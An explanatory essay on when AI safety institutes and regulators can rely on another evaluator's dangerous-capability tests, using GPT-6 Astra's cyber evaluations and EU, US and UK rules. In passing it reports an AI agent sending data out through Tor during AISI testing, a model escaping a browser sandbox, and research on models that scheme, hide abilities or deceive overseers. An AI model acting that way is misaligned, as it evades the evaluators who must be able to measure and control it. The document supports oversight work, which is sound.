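# When one AI evaluator can rely on another's safety testing

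## What it means to rely on someone else's test

An organization relies on another's test when it uses the result in its own decision instead of repeating the test in full. Many regulated industries depend on this practice. A medicines regulator may accept a foreign regulator's inspection of a factory, and an aviation authority may accept much of what another authority found when it approved an engine. The practice is new in AI. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test the most advanced AI models for abilities that could cause severe harm, chiefly the ability to help with cyber-attacks and with biological or chemical weapons. These institutes cannot test every model for every danger. Developers and private evaluators also test these models, so an institute, or a regulator with no testers of its own, must decide when someone else's result is good enough to act on.

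GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because three organisations tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of this ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how Irregular, a private security lab, tested the same ability with its own challenges. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks against real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a third test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its engineers had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Astra broke into it in every completed run, the institute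 wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The US centre CAISSI has cyber risks on its list of duties, so it has to decide whether to test Astra as well or rely on the results from the British institute, Irregular or OpenAI. It could also share the work with another evaluator. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports on a Chinese model that the two bodies evaluated together (CAISI was CAISSI's name until that autumn).

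The published results on Astra point in the same direction but do not fully agree. OpenAI's experts saw the model escape the protective sandbox of a hardened browser, which took 29 hours against a build that lacked some production protections and another 12 against the official release. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both results may well be right, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular worked without the public internet and chose other targets. But an official who had read only Irregular's account could reasonably doubt that Astra met a threshold worded around hardened systems, a doubt that OpenAI's account would give no reason to hold. To decide which result to rely on, the official needs to know what goes into such a test.

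### What a dangerous-capability evaluation consists of

An evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and by what route. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls, and an intrusion into international finance with losses in the billions. It also covers a model attacking a target nobody asked it to attack. The threat model determines what the tests have to resemble. An expert's prompts, for example, would not show what an inexperienced criminal could do with the model. For that threat, the AI Security Institute suggested in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that evaluators might take their prompts from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems.

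Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so evaluators use proxy tasks. Some are question sets, and others are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must find a piece of data hidden in a target computer. Cyber ranges are larger tasks, which the AI Security Institute uses to test whether a model can plan and sustain a long attack across a simulated network. Domain experts may also probe the model by hand. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

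A test score can be a poor proxy for a model's ability without anyone noticing. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives the source code and the patch that fixed each flaw, and must turn the flaw into an attack. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a set of 20 more recent flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and Astra still did far better on it than its predecessor.

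Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators refine the prompts, supply software tools, train the model further on similar tasks, or remove the safeguards that make it refuse. If they do this poorly, the model can look safer than it is. The computing budget also matters. In data from Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, the cost of each success falls at first as the model gets more computing, then rises once the extra computing goes into runs that have already gone wrong. A tester who stops too early may record a failure where one who continued would have recorded a break-in. Because the institute switched off Astra's cyber safeguards, its result describes the underlying model, which the public cannot reach in the ordinary product.

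Scoring causes a surprising amount of trouble because two benchmarks can score similar performance very differently. On ExploitBench, the grader checks 16 steps for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses, and the model gets five attempts. If any attempt reaches the last step, the flaw scores 100 percent. Otherwise, its score is the number of different steps the model completed across all attempts, divided by 16, so four steps earn 25 percent. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the same system card, gives no partial credit. A model that got most of the way on every task but never finished would score fairly well on ExploitBench and zero on ExploitGym.

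Even a single set of runs can produce two accurate but different measures of success. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 out of 10 of Irregular's long attack scenarios, and its average success rate was 59 percent. The first figure is relevant to whether an attack is possible, and the second to how reliably the model could help an attacker.

Comparing scores across testers is even harder. The Decoder reported that when the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3, they found that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench. Astra scored 100 percent two months later, and much of the reason is surely that it is a better model. But OpenAI had also adjusted the scoring metric and its test infrastructure since its previous system card, and it says these changes raised scores slightly.

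The last element is the threshold, the point at which a result is supposed to change what somebody does. Some thresholds are numerical. For one biology task, predicting which engineered virus shells will assemble properly, OpenAI provisionally set a threshold of 0.600 on a scale of rank correlation, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, and Astra scored 0.528. Others are descriptions, such as the Critical cyber threshold. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. No benchmark score translates directly into that description. OpenAI's expert-led tests covered a browser and an operating system, and deciding what those results implied about "many" systems took judgement. Anyone who relies on OpenAI's conclusion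 relies on that judgement as well as the measurements.

### Who tests, and what their work amounts to

First-party testing is testing by the product's maker. Second-party testing is by an organization with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that tests a model before giving it access to the bank's systems. Third-party testing is by an organization independent of both. OpenAI's own evaluations are first-party, no matter how skilled its experts are and even when outsiders wrote the benchmark. OpenAI counts Irregular's work as third-party testing.

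In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguished three uses of outside assessors. They may confirm the developer's work, test its claims with their own methods, or supplement a team that lacks people or expertise. An assessor who fills a gap in the developer's team is formally an independent third party but is doing part of the developer's first-party testing.

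Four other terms that are often confused are testing, inspection, certification and accreditation, and a bicycle helmet can illustrate the differences. In testing, a laboratory drops the helmet onto an anvil and measures the shock to the dummy head inside. In inspection, an inspector visits the factory, examines helmets from the production line and judges whether they meet the requirements. In certification, a certification body reviews the evidence and attests that this model of helmet meets the safety standard. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that the laboratory is competent to do impact tests. Accreditation doesn't cover the helmet itself, so an accredited laboratory can test a very poor helmet and should report that it is poor. Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for all of these activities.

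The AI Security Institute has called the science of dangerous-capability evaluation "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, so when the institute says it tested a model, it is not saying the model is safe.

That institute is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began building its evaluation team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Its American counterpart has changed names twice. In a June 2025 presentation, NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that houses the centre, set out the plan to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's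 *Super Intelligence* page, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last task is relevant to any foreign authority considering relying on the centre's results.

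The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so it considers test results as a regulator with its own legal duties.

All three belong to a network of institutes that dates from 2024. Formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They met in Seoul in 2026 as they completed their first best-practice guidance, which the UK institute summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers, among other things, how to make evaluations comparable.

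Besides Irregular, those evaluators include METR and Apollo Research. METR is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their overseers or pursue hidden aims. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tested Astra's biological capabilities before release.

### Four degrees of reliance

The weakest form of reliance is using another evaluator's result to decide what to test. For example, an institute that learns from OpenAI how well Astra attacks browsers might use its own limited testing time on company networks instead. The institute still bases its conclusion about the model on its own test.

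An authority goes further when it accepts a result after checks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors may rerun the evaluation, review whether the method measures what it should, or look for gaps in the argument from the results to the safety conclusion. Assessors usually don't rerun the full evaluation, but repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The authority makes a new decision each time and can reject the result.

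Under acceptance by default with spot checks, the authority decides in advance to trust the evaluator. It accepts each new result unless something looks wrong, and repeats a sample, perhaps one in ten, as a check on the evaluator's work. This saves far more work than checking every result, but it requires the authority to know far more about the evaluator. The Forum's description of the field suggests that this knowledge is hard to get, because few organisations can do rigorous third-party assessments of frontier models and their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

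In the strongest form of reliance, a law or an agreement between governments requires an authority to accept another body's result as sufficient, usually with some exceptions, even if its own staff would have preferred not to. Its officials are then trusting the process used to approve the tester, quite possibly years earlier, rather than a particular result they have checked themselves.

### What repeating a test costs and what it buys

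The computing for a test run is cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest successful run against Zero Energy, by Astra's successor GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Decoder reported that runs on an older UK range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, cost from $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro to about $85 with one of Anthropic's Claude models.

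Safety testing mainly requires people and time. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building Zero Energy. The UK institute's testing scheme allows one to two weeks for a light automated evaluation, including reporting, and several weeks for the most intensive kind. An institute that already has a range can therefore test one more model with little extra work, while one that starts from nothing needs months of work from scarce experts. To replicate a test exactly, the second tester also needs a near-identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the prompts, and the developer may regard some of that as a trade secret.

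Delay is also a drawback. The UK institute published its Zero Energy results almost three months after OpenAI's system card, and by then Astra already had a successor.

Each extra test also carries some risk. To see what a capable attacker could achieve, the AI Security Institute tests models with access to the open internet and with the developers' protective filters switched off. On 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. If ten institutes each repeated such a test, a similar incident could happen at any of them.

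Repeating a test does, however, guard against the developer's interest in a convenient answer and plain mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often turns up errors in how the original testers ran an evaluation, or shows that the outcome depended on small changes of wording. Rerunning the same tasks will not reveal that they were the wrong ones. For that, the second tester needs a different method. In the Astra case, OpenAI's evidence dealt mainly with finding and exploiting flaws in individual pieces of software. Zero Energy required a whole attack through a defended network, so it provided evidence on the other half of OpenAI's threshold, about which OpenAI had published less. Thesis9 reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start in this second test.

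The value of repeating a test also depends on what the first tester found. A working exploit is close to proof, because anyone who has it and a copy of the target software can run it. A report that a model could not break in can't be checked this way, so readers have only the tester's word that the attempt was serious. If OpenAI had placed Astra just below Critical, there would have been a much stronger case for another institute to spend weeks on the same question.

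## What current law lets an authority accept

None of the main rules on frontier AI in the EU, the US or the UK yet requires an authority to accept someone else's dangerous-capability result, which would be the strongest form of reliance. The rules mostly determine whom a developer must bring in, what evidence the authority receives, and whether the authority can insist on testing the model itself. They differ a good deal, and some that look like testing requirements are about something else.

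### The EU Code of Practice

The EU comes closest to requiring an outside capability test. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a category that covers the most advanced models. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to assess at least four risks before release: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

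Besides the developer's own tests, Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model for each of these risks, unless an exemption applies. To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and security protocols for the information it handles. It must also have agreed to protect any commercial secrets it will see. The Code does not require a licence, an accreditation or a place on an official list. For evaluation teams in general, Appendix 3.4 suggests some indicative signs of expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field.

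An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free of the developer's control when it reaches its conclusions. The definition sets no limit on the share of its income an evaluator can earn from one developer before it counts as financially dependent.

The developer must also give the evaluator adequate access, which may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time to test it. Under the Code, a testing period of 20 business days or more is appropriate for most risks and methods. The developer may not store or analyse the model's inputs and outputs during the tests without the evaluator's permission.

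The developer is the first to judge whether the evaluator is good enough, and it explains its choice in its Model Report, the safety file that each signatory sends to the EU AI Office. For instance, if OpenAI offered Irregular's work on Astra as the external evaluation of cyber risk, OpenAI would have to explain why Irregular was qualified.

The AI Office may disagree, but it is still developing a scale for judging evaluators. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Office published its responses in October with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and cautioned that its views might change. In late November it was still asking who could grade evaluators with employee-like access, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*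 for a workshop on embedded assessment.

The Model Report must give the Office all the results that bear on the risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Reports from outside evaluators must be included if they are available and confidentiality allows.

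However, the Office may not receive these reports until three weeks after the model goes on the market. The developer must normally submit its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim version by then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead, but it need not include the external evaluators' reports.

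### When the Code excuses the outside test

A signatory to the Code can go without an external evaluation if it looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. It has to start looking early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code sets no figure for how much this should count.

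The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, whose assessment the developer relies on instead. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Claude family as an example. If Anthropic trained Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and showed that Opus, the most capable, was safe, the company could largely exempt the other two from the full process, provided they had similar safeguards.

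For each risk, the new model must pass a three-part comparison with the reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, although the Code tolerates small increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, such as in capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. The developer makes this comparison itself and justifies it in the Model Report.

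This is reasonable for a smaller version of a well-tested model. It is less reassuring when the reference model was on the market before the Code came out, because such a model can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. The developer only has to know enough about the older model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An authority that wants to rely on the new model's safety case should ask what evidence there is that the old one is safe.

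If the reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or put the newer model through the full process. Astra had a successor in less than three months.

### The Commission's power to test for itself

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself rather than rely only on what the developer sends. *Article 92* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, lets the Office do this on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may check whether a provider is meeting its obligations if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, for which the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. The Office therefore has to request information before it tests a model for compliance,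 but the law sets no such order for systemic risk, so there it could test a model even if the developer's documents looked good.

For these tests, the Commission can demand access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

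The Commission may also appoint independent experts to test on its behalf. It can find them through an open call, public procurement or the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission. It must also consider their contracts with the developer concerned, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months.

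A private lab that had recently tested models under contract could therefore expect questions about its independence, but the regulation does not automatically disqualify it. A strict ban might well have excluded many of the people with the most experience testing frontier models. Developers can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

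These rules are separate from the rules for evaluators that developers hire. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop, the AI Office expressly left its own appointed experts out of the discussion. So an evaluator acceptable in a developer's Model Report may still be unacceptable as the Commission's expert.

How often the Office runs its own tests will depend largely on its staffing. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers began on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit, even though they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk rules. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers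 from the AI Office's first requests for information*), which suggests it is starting with documents.

Neither the Code nor Article 92 gives special standing to a foreign government's test results. Article 39 of the Act covers foreign assessment bodies, but only for high-risk AI systems. However, the Code's definition of an external evaluator is not limited to private or European organisations, so a developer could perhaps put forward a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The AI Office can also read the institute's published results.

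### Audits in Illinois, descriptions in California and New York

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement comes from SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Act as the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers.

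The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the outcome. It must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published safety documents, though it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read material on its premises. The audit must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

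The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report assesses the developer's internal controls and describes the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The state receives only a redacted copy, which the developer must also publish with a summary within 30 days. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. An official who wants to rely on the audit may therefore be unable to see the details behind its conclusions.

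An audit under the Act checks whether a developer has done what the Act requires, but it does not test the model's capabilities. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its danger thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. If the framework promises a cyber evaluation before every release, the auditor can confirm that the evaluation took place, that the right manager saw the result and that the promised safeguards followed. All this could be true even if the testers had stopped long before the model had enough computing time to break into anything. A clean audit would still help an authority that was considering the developer's own results, because it would make a skipped or misreported test less likely, but the authority would need to find out separately whether the test was adequate.

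California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require less. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Latham & Watkins call this "a self-described policy commitment". A developer that makes little use of third parties could apparently comply by saying so. The description shows officials how a developer approaches outside testing but gives them no assurance that the testers are competent.

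The Illinois Act also contains a reliance rule, but it concerns compliance with a federal standard, not a test result. The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent to the Act. A developer that declares that it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets that standard. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the federal standard must match Illinois's duties on risk assessment and independent audits, whereas the corresponding provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting. The federal government's current testing scheme is unlikely to qualify, since it is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities.

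### The federal cyber tests

That scheme began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it, making them "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to these models before they are first released to "trusted partners", a group meant to include critical infrastructure firms.

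By early August, the White House had finished the voluntary testing framework that the order called for, and talks on the next steps were under way, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests are meant to measure models' offensive abilities before wide release.

The order is public, but the benchmark and its threshold are secret. There is also no public definition of a covered frontier model, and there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This secrecy has some justification, since developers could train models on a published test and criminals might learn from its tasks, but it also makes the results hard for anyone else to use. A foreign institute that learned a model had crossed the NSA's threshold would have good reason to test that model soon. But it could hardly accept the finding in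 place of its own test without knowing what the model had done, or with what tools and computing budget.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that when one official both sets and applies the standard, nobody outside the system is responsible for catching errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take time and money, but the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

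### The UK and other countries

Testing in the UK is voluntary. The AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter have pointed out. It can therefore use anyone's result on its scientific merits, but it has no regulatory power to make a developer supply missing details.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover independent checks, human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use. The compact is only a proposal for now, so it gives no evaluator's result legal standing. Governments that adopted it would have to agree on who may carry out the checks and whether a check in one country counts in another.

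Binding rules are scarce elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the study's four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost no public evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

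These are counts of provisions, so a passage in a national strategy can count as much as an article of a statute. Even so, an official in most of these countries can't assume that the law there requires a developer to supply any test results. The official will often have to work with whatever developers, private evaluators and foreign institutes have chosen to share.

| Regime | Whose result counts | For what | Who judges the tester |
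|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer's evaluators and, unless an exemption applies, qualified independent ones | Deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable | The developer first, then the AI Office when it reviews compliance |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | Checking compliance or investigating systemic risk | The Commission, though developers may object to an expert |
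| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | Compliance with the Act, not the model's capabilities | The developer, under the Act's criteria; the attorney general enforces the Act |
| California and New York | Any third party the developer uses | The developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | The developer |
| US Executive Order 14409 and the August 2026 framework | The federal government's classified assessment | Deciding whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | No outside body; the NSA director sets and applies the standard |
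| UK | The AI Security Institute's, and any other result it finds convincing | Research and voluntary testing, with no fixed legal effect | The institute |

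## Deciding how much weight a borrowed result can bear

The law rarely specifies how far an official should trust someone else's test. The official has to judge that from what the tester established, how likely the tester was to miss a real danger, and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

### Stating the claim

People tend to broaden results when they repeat them. A hurried official could restate Irregular's finding about its own hardened targets as "Astra can't break into hardened systems", which OpenAI's tests contradict.

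A careful statement of a borrowed result specifies the model version, whether its safeguards were on, what tools and internet access it had, its computing budget and number of attempts, and the threshold the tester had in mind. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, says that without the elicitation details, a claim about capabilities "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than changing the model version.

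The statement should also include the tester's aim. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the international network of institutes agrees that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for, such as a model's best performance or its performance in expected use. A test run with safeguards on gives little evidence of what a thief could do with stolen model weights. One criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is that elicitation for dangerous capabilities should match what likely attackers could manage.

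Evidence that supports a narrow claim fairly well may hardly support a broader one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review, which took about four person-months, of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. An authority that relies on DeepMind's tests can borrow the first claim but needs a further argument for the second.

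### Finding a capability and failing to find one

If a tester shows that a model can do something dangerous, it hardly matters who the tester is, because another competent team can reproduce the result. That team should still check that the model did not have an unfair head start and that the task resembles the real danger. The second check is hard in chemistry and biology, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

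A failure to find the capability is different, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have tried hard enough. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how much the computing budget alone can matter. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

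More computing does not always help. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, nearly doubling the usual maximum budget raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. An authority should ask for the whole curve of success against budget, because a model's failure is more convincing if the curve has flattened. Even a flat curve may reflect a limit in the test software rather than the model. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores at large budgets, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small to show what this year's can do.

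Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the problem in mathematical form. They place all dangers on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate, which makes it a lower bound. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level u, the probability of failing to notice that a model at level y has crossed a lower threshold y* is:

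exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

The miss rate therefore falls as the tests become more sensitive and as the model rises further above the threshold. If the tests miss 20% of models one step above the threshold, then at the same sensitivity they would miss only 4% of models two steps above it. A "below threshold" report is least reliable for a model that is just above the threshold.

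*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can never establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, since a capable model could behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. After release, outsiders may also elicit more capability than the developer did, especially when anyone can download the weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish their capability results as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions.

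### What a "below threshold" report is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change an official's mind. As an illustration, suppose there are 1,000 models that look much like the one in question before testing, and 100 of them exceed the danger threshold, a prior probability of 10%. If the tester has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it wrongly reports 45 of the 900 models below the threshold as above it and correctly clears the other 855.

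If the tester's miss rate is 20%, the tester also clears 20 of the 100 dangerous models. That makes 875 "below threshold" reports, of which 20 are wrong, or 2.3%. In general, with prior p, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the probability that a cleared model is dangerous is:

pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Miss rate | Dangerous models cleared | All models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
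|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| 60% | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |

A tester who misses 60% does little more than confirm what the official already thought. Such a miss rate is plausible for rare behaviour. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the chance that a model would pass 520 test prompts, the number in the widely used benchmark AdvBench. A model that produces harmful output once in 100 prompts would almost always fail at least once, but one that does so once in 1,000 would pass every prompt 59% of the time.

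The prior also matters. If the model's predecessor had come close to the threshold, an official might start from 30% instead of 10%, and a clean report from the tester with a 20% miss rate would lower that to 8.3%.

The same arithmetic shows why an evaluator can accept a positive result from almost any competent tester. Starting from the 10% prior, an "above threshold" report from the tester with a 20% miss rate raises the probability to 64%, because there are 45 false alarms for every 80 real detections. If a second team reproduces the exploit, and this cuts false alarms to one in 1,000, the probability rises to about 99%. It would still be about 98% if the original tester missed 60% of dangerous models, so a high miss rate does little to weaken a reproduced positive result.

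The acceptable level of remaining risk depends on the consequences of error. Under Kaur's decision rule, an authority that considers an undetected danger 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should accept a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. In the example, the tester's miss rate would have to be at most about 8.5%. If the authority considered the danger 1,000 times as bad, the miss rate would have to be below 0.9%. If it considered the danger only 10 times as bad, a tester who missed 85% of dangerous models would be good enough, so the test would hardly matter.

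### When two evaluators miss the same danger

Suppose a second evaluator with the same error rates also reports that the model is below the threshold. If its misses are independent of the first evaluator's, it will catch 16 of the 20 dangerous models that the first one cleared. Only 4 remain among the roughly 816 models that both have cleared, and the chance of danger drops from 2.3% to about 0.5%. If both evaluators miss for the same reason, all 20 remain and the second report does not reduce the risk at all. (It even edges up to 2.4%, because the second evaluator's false alarms remove a few safe models from the cleared group.)

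Independent teams don't necessarily make independent mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same anti-missile program without discussing it with one another, then ran a million test cases in 1984. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than independence would predict, and in some cases eight failed together. People working separately had apparently found the same parts of the problem difficult. The same could easily be true of evaluators trying to get a model to attack a network.

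A second line of evidence can be valuable even when it is not fully independent of the first. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled a safety system backed by testing and a formal proof. In one plausible case, the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other cases, a second argument that entirely supported the first lowered overall confidence. Their example is idealised, and they leave open whether real experts would run into this problem.

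In AI testing, the most obvious reason evaluators miss the same risk is that they use the same benchmark, and it leaves out an important route to harm. Shared elicitation tools are easier to overlook. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiments in Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and kept its default method of summarising a model's earlier work when the record grew too long. If a default like this drops a detail the model needs, everyone who keeps it may record the same failure. Access can also be a shared cause, because outside evaluators who are all given the same model with its refusals intact may all report the same reassuring result.

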